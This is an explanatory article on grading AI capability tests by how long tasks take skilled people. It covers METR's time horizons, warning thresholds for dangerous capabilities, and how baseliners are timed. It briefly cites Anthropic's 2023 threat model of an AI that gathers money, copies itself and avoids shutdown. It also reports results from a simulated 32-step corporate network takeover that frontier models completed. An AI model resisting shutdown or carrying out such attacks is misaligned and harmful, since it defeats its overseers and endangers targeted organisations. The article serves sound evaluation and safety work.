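# Grading AI capability tests by how long the tasks take skilled people

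## What it means to grade tasks by human time

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do something that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into a computer network, helping to develop a biological weapon or copying itself beyond human control. AI developers, government institutes and non-profit organisations run these tests. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a paper from the Berkeley research non-profit METR, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) note that many leading developers have committed to basing their safeguards on measured capabilities.

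Evaluators often arrange the tasks as a *capability ladder*, a set of test tasks in order of difficulty that leads up to a capability they judge dangerous. A *rung* is a group of tasks of about the same difficulty. When a system passes a rung, the developer carries out a response stated in advance or runs a further test. To order the tasks, evaluators need a measure of difficulty. One candidate is *human time*, the time a skilled person needs to complete a task successfully. Evaluators either time paid volunteers or ask an expert for an estimate.

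### Why evaluators build ladders

A test of only the dangerous act itself would first give a positive result when the danger already existed. Evaluators therefore look for precursor capabilities, weaker abilities that should appear earlier. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) set out the reasoning in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*: as long as a system shows no precursor, its developer assumes that some further scaling is safe, and the difference in difficulty between precursor and danger leaves time to put safeguards in place. Some people call this difference a "safety buffer". Barnett and Thiergart find the buffer explicit in the first safety frameworks of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and implicit in OpenAI's.

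Critics of using precursor capabilities as warning signs argue that the buffer may be smaller than the developer expected, so the dangerous capability could arrive between rounds of tests. The precursor and the dangerous capability may also arrive together, for instance because a third factor produces both. *Declare and Justify* (2024), an earlier paper by the same critics, addressed the first worry by requiring that the gap be large enough, and the tests frequent enough, for evaluators to catch the warning signs in time.

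A good scale of difficulty helps with that condition because an evaluator can use it to measure the gap and judge whether the tests come often enough. It helps much less with precursors that arrive too late. If a system goes from the bottom of the scale to the top between two tests, it passes every level at once, however carefully the evaluator spaced them. At most, the evaluator can use the scale to record how far earlier systems moved from one release to the next, which is some evidence about how likely such a jump is.

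*Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) treats precursors as smaller components of a high-impact capability, ranging from basic skills to skills close to catastrophe. Finding a leaked password, for example, is a component of a break-in. Evaluators can also use easier versions of the whole dangerous task as precursors, such as breaking into a badly defended machine. They can rank both kinds together if there is some way to measure how hard each one is.

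### What a label leaves out

The simplest way to grade tasks by difficulty is to sort them into "easy", "medium" and "hard". This does little more than rank the tasks within one test, since one team's "hard" may be another team's "medium". The labels also don't show how much harder one level is than another. If AI systems took a year to get from the easy tasks to the medium ones, nobody could tell from the labels whether the hard ones are six months away or five years.

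Labels that refer to a group of people are somewhat better, but one label can still cover tasks that take very different amounts of time. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) reports that the UK's AI Safety Institute and OpenAI distinguished high-school, university and professional hacking contests. Cybench is a public collection of 40 challenges from four recent professional-level contests. In each challenge, the player must exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve a secret string. Cybench grades each challenge by *first-solve time*, the time until the first team in the contest solved it. These times range from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes, a factor of 747 among tasks that would all be labelled "professional".

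Human time, unlike difficulty labels, measures every task in the same unit. Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, calls it a "common currency" between very different kinds of task. The version of METR's task suite announced in January (METR, 2026) has 228 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Their human times range from one second to more than 20 hours, and METR measured most of these by timing skilled professionals at work.

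Human time puts very different tasks in one order, which would be hard to do by subject matter. In the examples from Kwa and colleagues, picking the shell script out of four file names takes a person 3 seconds, looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia takes a minute, and repairing the input files of a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes. Writing a script that converts data from one format to another, by rules the programmer has to infer, takes 56 minutes. Rewriting a financial testing tool to run thirty times faster on a graphics processor takes 8 hours.

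In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) relate grading by human time to item-response theory. Exam designers have long used this set of methods to estimate the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together, from the pattern of right and wrong answers. The resulting scale has no natural unit. If task difficulty is tied to something outside the test, such as human time, an AI system's ability can be expressed in the same unit, here minutes or hours. Nguyen and Fithian regard this as the key idea in METR's work. They contrast it with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which can combine many different tests but is harder to interpret because its scale isn't tied to anything outside the tests.

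For a warning ladder, the greatest benefit of grading tasks by human time is probably that the rungs and AI progress are measured in the same unit. An evaluator who knows that a rung is at 16 hours, and how fast the best systems have been moving up the scale, can estimate when they will reach it.

Human time ranks tasks by how difficult they are for people. Ord points out that AI systems fail at some spatial puzzles that people solve quickly, and quickly do some things that would take people an extremely long time. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), on tests of a coding model, notes that Cybench's difficulty ratings do not always match how AI models perform. Human time is a proxy for how difficult tasks are for AI, and its accuracy needs to be checked for each kind of task.

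### Why the scale is logarithmic

If four tasks take skilled people 1, 4, 16 and 64 minutes, the gaps between them are 3, 12 and 48 minutes, but each task takes four times as long as the one before, which is two doublings. A logarithmic scale counts doublings, so it spaces the four tasks evenly, at 0, 2, 4 and 6. These positions are values of log₂, the logarithm to base 2, which is the number of times one must double 1 to reach a given number.

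One reason to measure task length in doublings is that an extra minute matters a lot on a one-minute task but hardly matters on an eight-hour one. Another is that the tasks range from one second to 20 hours, a factor of 72,000. On an ordinary axis, every task under ten minutes would fit in the first hundredth of the length, whereas a logarithmic axis spreads the range over about 16 equally spaced doublings.

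The data also support using a logarithmic scale. Kwa and colleagues found that the times different people take on the same task are roughly log-normally distributed. This means the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve, so taking twice the typical time is about as common as taking half of it. For this reason they average people's times with the geometric mean, which is equivalent to averaging the logarithms. They also found that the average success rate of AI systems declines in a fairly straight line as the logarithm of human time increases (R² of about 0.8, where 1 would be a perfect fit).

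However, each doubling of human time may not add the same amount of difficulty for an AI system, and Nguyen and Fithian find that it does not in part of METR's scale.

### The success curve and the time horizon

No AI system completes every task up to a certain length and fails at everything longer. Its chance of success declines as tasks get longer, and the *success curve* describes the decline:

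p = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here p is the system's chance of completing a task, and t is the task's human time. The system's 50% time horizon is h, in the same unit as t, and b is a positive number that sets how steeply the curve falls. The function exp raises e, about 2.718, to the power in the brackets. The difference log₂ h − log₂ t is the number of times the task's length would have to double to reach the horizon. If the task is as long as the horizon, the difference is zero, exp(0) is 1, and p is 1/2.

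To obtain the curve, METR has each system attempt each task several times, records each attempt as a success or a failure, and finds the h and b that best fit the results. METR treats the human times as fixed, so it estimates only h and b for each system.

A hypothetical system with a horizon h of 16 minutes and a slope b of 0.69 would perform as follows on the small ladder.

| Human time of the task | log₂ t | Chance of success |
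|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0 | 94% |
| 4 minutes | 2 | 80% |
| 16 minutes | 4 | 50% |
| 64 minutes | 6 | 20% |

The *50% time horizon* is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%, here 16 minutes. The *80% time horizon* is the human time at which it crosses 80%, here 4 minutes. With this slope, each doubling of task length halves the odds of success, which are 4 to 1 at 4 minutes, 2 to 1 at 8 minutes and even at 16 minutes. The last row matters to anyone who uses the horizon as a warning, because the system still completes one in five attempts at tasks four times longer than its 50% horizon.

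The ratio between the two horizons depends only on the slope, b. With a slope of 1.39, twice as steep, the same system, with its 50% horizon of 16 minutes, would have an 80% horizon of 8 minutes. Among the real systems that Kwa and colleagues tested, the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon, or a little over two doublings, which is close to the invented example. They fitted a separate slope for each system. Nguyen and Fithian, confirming an earlier METR result, find that a single slope shared by all systems better predicts results left out of the fitting. If the slope is shared, switching from the 50% to the 80% horizon shortens every system's horizon by the same factor.

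The slope is also the less reliable part of the fit. In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) explains that the fitted curve is very sensitive to how systems do on very easy tasks. This sensitivity tends to make the slope too shallow, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% one. For recent models, other reasonable curves gave 50% horizons up to 35% lower and 80% horizons up to 100% higher.

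A model's success rate can vary widely between tasks, even when they are all about as long as its 50% horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where the organisation posts its measurements, gives results for GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If a test has only two or three tasks of a given length, that length could therefore look easy or impossible depending on which tasks the evaluator picked.

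### Doubling time and rung spacing

The *doubling time* is the calendar time in which the time horizon of the best AI system doubles. Researchers estimate it by plotting the logarithm of each leading system's horizon against its release date and fitting a straight line. Kwa and colleagues put it at about seven months for 2019 to 2025, with signs of faster growth from 2024. Nguyen and Fithian stress that release dates are not used to calculate the horizons, so the method does not build in the steady exponential growth that METR observed.

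*Rung spacing* is the ratio between the human times of neighbouring rungs, counted in doublings. On the ladder of 1, 4, 16 and 64 minutes, the ratio is 4, so the spacing is two doublings. Multiplying the spacing by the doubling time gives the average time the best systems take to climb one rung. If the doubling time were six months, they would take a year per rung on this ladder and six months per rung on a ladder of 1, 2, 4 and 8 minutes.

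Some timing errors matter little. If the people the testers timed were slow, and every human time is twice what it should be, then every task length and every horizon is one doubling too high, but the ratios between them and the doubling time don't change. An error in the doubling time matters far more in a long-range forecast. Kwa and colleagues work through a forecast that starts from OpenAI's o1, which has a horizon of 39 minutes, and runs to a horizon of one working month, about eight doublings away. Halving the starting horizon delays the forecast by 0.6 years, while doubling the doubling time delays it by 4.8 years.

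### Human time is not running time

Human time measures how difficult a task is, so a two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks an AI system can complete, not how long it can work alone. In a January note on the method's limits, METR (2026) describes the horizon as the amount of serial human labour that a system can replace with a 50% success rate. According to METR's measurements page, AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, in part because they often write a program in one go where a person would write, test and revise.

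An evaluator cannot make a 16-hour task by combining sixteen one-hour tasks, because a long task has to be serial. METR does not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, since a thousand people could do them side by side in an hour. Its example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

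## Deciding how many hours of human work count as dangerous

An evaluator builds a capability ladder from the top down, because a lower rung is a warning only if it leads towards a particular danger. That danger usually starts as a description, such as criminals using an AI system to take over a company's network. The evaluator then has to convert the description into hours of human work.

### From a threat to a task length

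The description has to be specific before anyone can estimate hours from it. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023), which makes the Claude models, planned to work out which attackers might attempt what kind of attack, with what goals, and how likely and damaging the attack would be. Its staff would then decide which AI abilities would raise the risk to an unacceptable level. The target matters as much as the attacker, since breaking into a small firm with no security staff takes far less work than breaking into a bank.

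The evaluator then lists the work the harm requires and removes whatever the attacker could do without AI. Hours are a poor measure of threats that depend mainly on materials, money or access.

The evaluator estimates how many hours the remaining work takes in total and how many hours its longest indivisible part takes, because many short tasks are not equivalent to one long task. Suppose a harmful project takes a skilled person 400 hours, split into 50 separate 8-hour pieces. If a human organiser hands out the pieces and assembles the results, the AI system only has to complete 8-hour tasks. If the system has to run the whole project by itself, it must also divide and assemble the work, so the relevant length is somewhere between 8 and 400 hours, a range of 5.6 doublings.

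The estimate also depends on whose hours the evaluator counts. METR compares its task times to those of a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project yet. This comparison suits an attacker who has never seen the victim's network, but it suits AI research inside a company less well, because the staff know their own code and would finish the same work sooner.

Finally, the evaluator has to choose which success rate matters. An attacker who can retry easily and unnoticed needs only one success. With a 10% chance per attempt, ten independent attempts produce at least one success 65% of the time. If a failed attempt alerts the victim, the attacker needs a system that usually works the first time.

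This choice can change the warning level substantially. In the earlier example, each doubling of task length halves the odds of success. On that curve, a 10% chance of success at a 20-hour task requires a 50% time horizon of only 2.2 hours, while an 80% chance requires one of 80 hours. The two horizons are a little over five doublings apart, even though the threat and the estimate of the work are the same.

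### "The Last Ones", a 20-hour network attack

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute), describes a task built from a threat in this way. The institute already had a collection of hacking challenges, but even the hardest test one skill at a time. A real attack combines dozens of steps across many machines and takes experts hours, days or weeks. The institute therefore built "The Last Ones", which simulates an attack on a company network.

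The harm here is the takeover of a small company's network by someone who already has a way in. The attack takes 32 steps across about 20 machines, from exploring the network to controlling all of it. Each step depends on earlier ones, so a team could not save much time by dividing the work, and the attack is close to a single unbroken task. The institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

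That figure is for an easy target. The simulated company has no staff defending the network and no defensive software, and the AI system is not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview, a model from Anthropic, could attack small and weakly defended systems once it had access to the network. It could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. A defended version of the same attack would presumably take a person longer and so be a higher rung.

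Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. In each attempt it could process up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 followed within weeks. The news site The Decoder reported that GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts in the AI Security Institute's tests, but in May the institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave the count as 3 of 10. By then a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. It had also succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts at "Cooling Tower", a second simulated attack that no model had completed before.

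Ten attempts are too few to measure the improvement precisely. A system with a true success rate of 45% would succeed on 3 or fewer of 10 attempts about a quarter of the time, and on 6 or more about as often. The Cooling Tower result makes it more likely that the improvement is real. The AI Security Institute points out that later versions of the same model can change its estimates of what leading systems can do. A developer who tests only when releasing a new model may therefore miss the point at which a system reaches the next level.

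Even a low success rate can matter if an attacker can afford many attempts. In July, the AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the cost of a full-length run at about $85 for two earlier Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Ten such runs would cost less than the $1,000 that Anthropic treated in 2023 as roughly the price of eight hours of an expert's work. Retries would be riskier for the attacker if the victim had working alarms.

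### What the average number of steps adds

Before April 2026, no model had completed "The Last Ones", so a pass-or-fail score would have been zero for all of them. The institute also records the average number of steps each model completes, which separates weak systems from nearly successful ones.

A simplified calculation shows how much information the score of zero leaves out. Suppose a system has the same chance of completing each of the 32 steps, and an attempt ends at the first failure.

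| Chance of completing each step | Average steps completed | Attempts that finish |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | fewer than 1 in 1,000 |
| 90% | 9 | 3% |
| 95% | 15 | 19% |
| 98% | 23 | 52% |

A system with an 80% chance of completing each step and one with a 90% chance would both usually score zero out of ten, although the second would get twice as far. Above 90%, small gains in reliability rapidly increase the number of completed attacks. An evaluator who counted only completed attacks would see no progress for a long time and then a sudden jump, even though the average number of steps completed had already been rising.

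Real steps vary in difficulty. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average in April, against 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. Three of its ten attempts completed all 32 steps, so the other seven must have averaged about 18. Most of its lead therefore came from the three attempts it finished, while the other seven stopped on average only about two steps beyond Opus 4.6's average. A difficult stretch around the middle would produce this pattern if attempts that got past it usually finished.

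In July the AI Security Institute reported on two open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled, ending about as far along as Opus 4.5. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months earlier. The institute cautions that such curves don't show why a model stalls. The model may lack the hacking skill for a particular step or be unable to sustain a long plan.

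The reason for a failure affects how an evaluator should interpret it. In April, Mythos Preview failed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. The AI Security Institute noted that the failure was therefore not evidence that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. A person who could get the model past that obstacle might have found it capable of the rest.

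The number of steps completed also doesn't measure human time. Dividing 20 hours by 32 steps gives an average of 37.5 minutes per step, but a model that completes 16 steps has done ten hours' worth of work only if those 16 take people as long as the other 16. To grade parts of the attack by human time, the institute would need a time for each part. For now it leaves these simulations out of its time horizons, because it had only two simulations when it calculated the horizons.

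### Anthropic's tasks of 2 to 8 hours

Anthropic began using a range of hours as a warning level in 2023, and later kept the same range for a different purpose. In the 2023 policy, the threat was an AI system that could gather money, copy itself and avoid being shut down. The company wanted to test for simpler precursors of this, using tasks that an expert in the field, though not a world-class one, could finish in roughly 2 to 8 hours each. It gave no calculation deriving that range from the threat, and described its five sample tasks as placeholders.

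A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries. Anthropic reasoned that developers could probably raise a 10% success rate a lot without much effort. The model reached the warning level if it passed half the tasks. Anthropic would then have to pause training unless it already had the safeguards for the next level of risk.

These rules put the warning level much lower than "2 to 8 hours" suggests. To have an even chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent tries, a system needs a success rate of only 6.7% per try. On the example curve, a system with that success rate on 4-hour tasks has a 50% time horizon of about 17 minutes. With a curve twice as steep, the horizon would be about an hour. The real horizon was probably higher, because repeated tries don't help on tasks a system always fails, and GPT-5 always failed about a third of the tasks near its horizon.

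A year later, Anthropic (2024) applied the range to software engineering and made it a checkpoint with milder consequences. The company had concluded that the abilities it first considered did not call for the stronger safeguards. Its main concern in this area was now a model that could fully replace an entry-level researcher working remotely at Anthropic, or greatly accelerate AI development. If a model could not do a wide variety of 2–8 hour software tasks by itself, Anthropic would take that as sufficient evidence that it could do neither.

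Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) kept the checkpoint. By the time a model reached it, the company aimed to have met or nearly met a security standard designed to stop criminals and other non-state attackers from stealing the model. It would also publish an update and begin testing for the dangerous capabilities themselves. Anthropic did not define "a wide range" or give a success rate, so evaluators could disagree about whether a model had reached the checkpoint.

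A system that fails at an afternoon's programming is very unlikely to replace a researcher, but one that succeeds may still be far from doing so. The checkpoint is therefore useful for ruling out danger only until leading models pass it. In May 2026, when METR added Mythos Preview to its measurements, it warned that its tasks could no longer reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

The threshold that replaced the checkpoint is not defined in hours. Under the July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model crosses the threshold for AI research if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold is also crossed if the pace of AI progress doubles and automated research is plausibly the main cause.

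This is much closer to the feared outcome than an afternoon of programming, and much harder to test in advance. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". In July it had to revise the wording to exclude cases in which AI tools speed up research but overall progress stays level because other factors slow it down. It also suggests that earlier or more easily measured thresholds may be worth adding, and tasks graded by human time could provide them.

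### A requirement of a year or more

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has used a far longer task length for a related milestone. Its "automated coder" is an AI system that could take over all the programming at a leading AI company. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, had assumed that such a system would need a time horizon of three years of human work, or about 6,000 hours at 167 working hours a month. In April 2026 he cut the requirement to one year, or about 2,000 hours.

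Few programming tasks take one person a year, but one argument for the requirement is that test tasks are easier than the work they stand for. METR says that even an 8-hour horizon would not mean that AI could automate all jobs, partly because METR's tasks come with clear instructions and a computer can score them, while most jobs involve other people and goals that nobody can score automatically. A system might therefore need a horizon of hundreds of hours on test tasks before it could handle a week of less clearly defined work. The right size for that allowance is mostly a guess. METR sets no dangerous level on the page where it publishes its measurements.

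### How far apart the levels are

| Level | Human time | Doublings above 2 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's range, lower end | 2 hours | 0 |
| Anthropic's range, upper end | 8 hours | 2 |
| "The Last Ones" | 20 hours | 3.3 |
| Kokotajlo's requirement from April 2026 | about 2,000 hours | 10 |
| Kokotajlo's earlier requirement | about 6,000 hours | 11.6 |

Some of this spread arises because the levels serve different purposes. "The Last Ones" is a simulated attack, Anthropic deliberately set its range below the danger, and the automated coder is a milestone in a forecast. But Anthropic's later checkpoint and Kokotajlo's requirement both concern AI systems taking over the work of AI companies, and the gap between them, from 8 hours to one year, is still eight doublings. At 4.2 months per doubling, the rate the AI Security Institute derives from METR's results since late 2024, AI systems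 would take almost three years to close that gap.

By the same calculation, Kokotajlo's cut from three years to one brings the milestone forward by less than seven months. So it matters little if an evaluator's estimate of the hours in a well-described task is wrong by a factor of two or three. Decisions made before the estimate can shift the level much further, above all those about whether the work can be divided, how often the system has to succeed and how much harder real work is than a test.

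More careful timing would not settle those decisions or show how far below the dangerous level an evaluator should set the first warning threshold. In 2023 Anthropic aimed for a sixfold safety buffer between its tests and the dangerous level. It dropped the figure a year later because it thought the science of evaluation was not mature enough to determine how large the buffer should be.

If the evaluator sets the level too low, the result is a false alarm. Under Anthropic's first policy, the company would then pause training, check whether the model was close to the dangerous capability and, if it wasn't, write harder tests. If the level is too high, the model gains the dangerous capability before the alarm, and revising the tests afterwards can't recover the lost time. Evaluators therefore have reason to set the level towards the lower end when the estimates for a threat cover a wide range.

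## Timing skilled people on each task

A threshold of 8 hours is ambiguous until the evaluator decides whom to time and how. METR has published most of its procedure, and outsiders have reanalysed the resulting times, so other teams can see how to copy the method and where it may go wrong.

### METR's procedure

The 228 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1, the suite METR introduced in January 2026, come from three collections. SWAA (Software Atomic Actions) consists of single-step tasks, such as picking which of four files is most likely to contain a password. HCAST has longer tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. RE-Bench consists of open-ended machine learning research problems, on which people try to get the best score they can.

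| Collection | Tasks | Human times | Whom METR timed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | its own staff |
| HCAST | 157 | 1 minute to about 30 hours | outside contractors |
| RE-Bench | 5 | 8 hours, by definition | outside contractors |

METR writes instructions for each task, from a sentence or two to a few paragraphs long, and supplies any code, data or documents needed. It also writes a program that scores the result. Kwa and colleagues checked that at least one person could complete each task from the instructions alone. They didn't count these trial runs as timings, because METR's own staff did many of them and conditions varied.

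METR then pays *baseliners*, skilled people who attempt the tasks while it times them. The baseliners in the 2025 study worked in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and had about five years of relevant experience on average. They had the same computer environment, instructions and scoring program as the AI agents. METR recorded their screens and audio so that reviewers could spot cheating. Kwa and colleagues kept 286 of about 460 attempts on HCAST tasks, discarding the failures and any attempt with a problem, such as the use of a forbidden AI tool.

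An HCAST task's human time is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If a task is scored with a number rather than a pass or fail, METR gives the people being timed a target score and later uses the same target for AI systems. For RE-Bench, METR instead fixes the time at 8 hours and sets the pass mark at the average score of people who worked for 7 to 9 hours. Many of those people must have scored below the pass mark, so "8 hours" doesn't mean quite the same thing in the two collections.

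SWAA tasks are too short for this arrangement. METR's staff do each task three or four times in a web application that stops the clock as soon as they answer. They can give only one answer on multiple-choice tasks, so they can't keep guessing until they are right.

### What to do with failed attempts

Suppose four programmers attempt the same task. Three finish, after 1, 2 and 4 hours, and the fourth gives up after 6. Under METR's rule, the human time is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4, which is 2 hours. The fourth programmer's 6 hours don't affect the result, though they are almost half of the total hours worked. Other rules give quite different times.

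| Rule for the failed attempt | Human time |
|---|---|
| Leave it out, as METR does | 2 h |
| Count it as a success after 6 hours | 2 h 38 min |
| Assume the person would have needed more than 6 hours | about 2 h 55 min |
| Divide all the hours worked by the number of successes | 4 h 20 min |

Counting the fourth programmer's failure as a 6-hour success is simple but unsound. If the programmer had quit after 30 minutes, this rule would have lowered the human time to 1 h 25 min, even though quitting early doesn't show that the task is easy.

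Treating the attempt as unfinished is better. If times vary between people as much as METR has measured, 2 h 55 min is the typical time that best fits three people who finished and one who was still working after 6 hours. If the fourth person had instead quit after 30 minutes, the same calculation would give 2 h 3 min, because quitting early is only weak evidence about how long the task is.

Dividing the total hours, including those spent on failed attempts, by the number of successes gives the hours of labour an employer would have to pay for per completed task. That may be the right measure for a threat in which criminals would otherwise hire people, some of whom would fail. It is less suited to ranking tasks by difficulty, because one baseliner who keeps working for a long time can double the result.

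All of these rules work poorly for a person who misread the instructions or lacked essential knowledge, because more time might not have helped. An evaluator should therefore record both the human time and the share of people who succeeded.

Failed attempts matter most for the longest tasks. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, a reanalysis of METR's human data, fits a success curve to the baseliners and estimates their success rate on 16-hour tasks at 22%. If that is right, the human times for such tasks come from roughly the most able or most persistent fifth of the people who tried. The typical baseliner would have needed longer, so leaving out failures probably makes the longest tasks look shorter than they are.

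However, some of these failures reflect a lack of patience rather than a lack of ability. Kwa and colleagues encouraged baseliners to give up on tasks they might not finish in a reasonable time. When the researchers reviewed the attempts, they also saw people give up on tasks that seemed within their abilities.

METR's baseliners had permission to stop, so their success rate is a doubtful standard for AI systems. The reanalysis still uses it to propose an alternative horizon, the longest task on which an AI system succeeds more often than the baseliners. GPT-5's horizon is 4.5 hours by this measure, compared with a 50% time horizon of 2.3 hours. The alternative horizon doubles every 1.9 months, while the 50% horizon doubles every 6.8 months.

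### Tasks without a valid timing

When nobody attempts a task under the official conditions, or too few people succeed, a METR researcher estimates the human time, sometimes with an expert's help. The evidence includes how long trial runs took under looser conditions and how long people needed for similar tasks. In the 2025 study, 21 of 169 tasks had estimated times. Nguyen and Fithian find that 29% of the tasks in Time Horizon 1.1, or about 66, have estimated times.

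The upper part of the scale depends on estimates more than that average suggests. METR's staff timed the 66 SWAA tasks, so the estimates presumably all fall among the 162 longer ones, where they make up about 40%. These longer tasks are also the ones that matter for a warning, since evaluators aren't worried about an AI system that can only do programming tasks that take a person 30 seconds.

In its March note on modelling, METR measured how far off the human times are likely to be. For some tasks, it checked earlier estimates against later successful timings. About 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of the true length, and about 80% of individual attempts were within a factor of three. The following figures, calculated from the spreads METR found, show how averaging several attempts reduces the error.

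| Source of the human time | Factor within which 80% of human times fall |
|---|---|
| Researcher's estimate | 3.8 |
| 1 successful attempt | 2.7 |
| 2 successful attempts | 2.0 |
| 4 successful attempts | 1.6 |
| 8 successful attempts | 1.4 |

If task length increases fourfold from each level to the next, an error of a factor of four puts a task one full level too high or too low. About one estimate in five would be at least that far off, but the mean time of four successful attempts almost never would be. Four more attempts would improve accuracy much less, so an evaluator with a fixed budget would usually do better to get a few timings for every task than many timings for some.

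Averaging several people's times only reduces errors that differ from person to person. If all the people timed are unusually fast, the mean of eight attempts is as biased as a single attempt.

Random errors in the human times also inflate the 50% horizons of the strongest systems, because the longest tasks in any list of uncertain times tend to be ones whose times came out too high. METR estimated the size of this effect by adding more random error to the human times, measuring how much the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to zero error. For Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon was about 12 hours, this suggested a reduction of 25–40%, although METR stresses that the uncertainty is very large. A cruder check, which counted every task longer than 8 hours as an 8-hour task, reduced recent models' horizons by only 10–15%.

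Time estimates for the longest tasks may be too high because of random error and too low because METR leaves out failed attempts. These two biases partly offset each other, but they can't be relied on to cancel out.

Errors in estimated times distort results more when they vary with the length of the task. Kwa and colleagues found an example in SWE-bench Verified, a public set of programming problems for which annotators had estimated how long people would take. The annotators' estimates for the easiest problems were lower than the times contractors actually needed, which made the weaker AI systems' horizons too short and the growth since then too steep. The doubling time for 2024 models was about 70 days on these problems and 104 days on METR's own tasks, a difference Kwa and colleagues attribute to the annotators' estimates.

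### Whose time to measure

Kwa and colleagues think METR's baseliners are probably much more skilled than the average software engineer, which shortens the human times. But the baseliners have much less *context* than ordinary employees, which lengthens the times. Context here means knowledge that an experienced employee uses but that isn't in the instructions and that most outside experts lack. For instance, someone who maintains a program may guess the cause of a fault from similar faults in the past.

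Context can greatly affect how long a task takes. METR gave its contractors five problems from one of its own code repositories, which its staff had already solved in the course of their work. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. That difference is 2.3 to 4.2 doublings, or roughly 10 to 18 months of AI progress at the recent rate used earlier of 4.2 months per doubling.

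METR also ran the AI models GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 on these problems. They did worse than expected from the maintainers' times, but about as well as expected from the contractors' times. This makes sense because an AI system, like the contractors, is usually new to the project. The test had only five problems and the models are now old, but the result is a reason to time newcomers when the aim is to predict what AI systems can do.

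A danger threshold may still be based on how long work takes insiders. Suppose an AI company's engineers say their most important work takes them 8 hours. METR's contractors could take 40 to 144 hours to do the same work. If the company compared its engineers' 8 hours directly with METR's horizons, it would raise the alarm 10 to 18 months too early, because a system with an 8-hour horizon on METR's scale may only be able to do work that takes an insider 27 to 96 minutes.

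Choosing between an expert and a competent person is harder, because the competent person may never finish the hardest tasks. If an expert needs 2 hours and a competent programmer needs 6, the choice changes the task's measured length by 1.6 doublings. When only the expert can complete a task, METR's rule automatically makes the expert the reference person. The standard of skill can therefore rise from one rung to the next without anyone deciding that it should. An evaluator can check for this by having some people attempt tasks on several neighbouring rungs.

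METR forbids baseliners from using AI tools, and other evaluators have good reason to do the same. If programmers could use AI, human times would fall whenever the tools improved. A task that took 4 hours one year might take 1 hour the next, so its place on the scale would fall by two doublings even though the task hadn't changed. But many programmers now work with AI every day, so their time without it may not match how long the job takes in practice. If the estimate of the dangerous level assumes people with AI tools, the evaluator needs to time a few tasks with and without AI to convert between the two.

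### Witkin's objection to the baseliners

The people METR timed may be too few and too alike to represent skilled programmers. Witkin writes in *Against the METR graph*, an essay published by Transformer, that the HCAST team recruited 140 engineers, mainly through METR employees' professional networks. Each attempted about four tasks on average. Witkin calculates that the 2025 study had about three successful attempts per task, many of them by the same people, and calls it unscientific to generalise from such a sample to all software engineers.

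Since 21 of the 97 HCAST tasks in the study had no valid timing, the 286 successes cover only 76 tasks. That is nearly four per task, slightly more than Witkin suggests. But the objection to the recruitment remains, and timing more people from the same networks wouldn't answer it. METR would need to have a different group repeat some of the tasks and compare the times.

Witkin also objects that METR paid people by the hour, at $50–$100, so they earned more by working slowly. Witkin describes two bonuses that METR paid on top of this. The bonus for success was half the hourly rate multiplied by the average time that all baseliners spent on the task, and the bonus for the fastest success was the full hourly rate multiplied by the same average.

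An engineer paid $80 an hour, on a task that took 3 hours on average, would get a bonus of $120 for succeeding and another $240 for being fastest. Finishing first in 2 hours would earn $520 in total, the same as succeeding in 5 hours without coming first. An engineer with a real chance of coming first had good reason to hurry, but one who expected to lose could earn another $80 by taking an extra hour. Hourly pay may have lengthened some completion times, though much less than it would have without the bonuses.

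People paid only for success would avoid tasks they might fail or spend much longer on them, and cautious people would check their work repeatedly before submitting it. An evaluator who wants to know how fast a skilled attacker could work should reward speed. An evaluator who wants to know whether people can do the task at all would learn more by offering a large bonus for success and a generous time limit.

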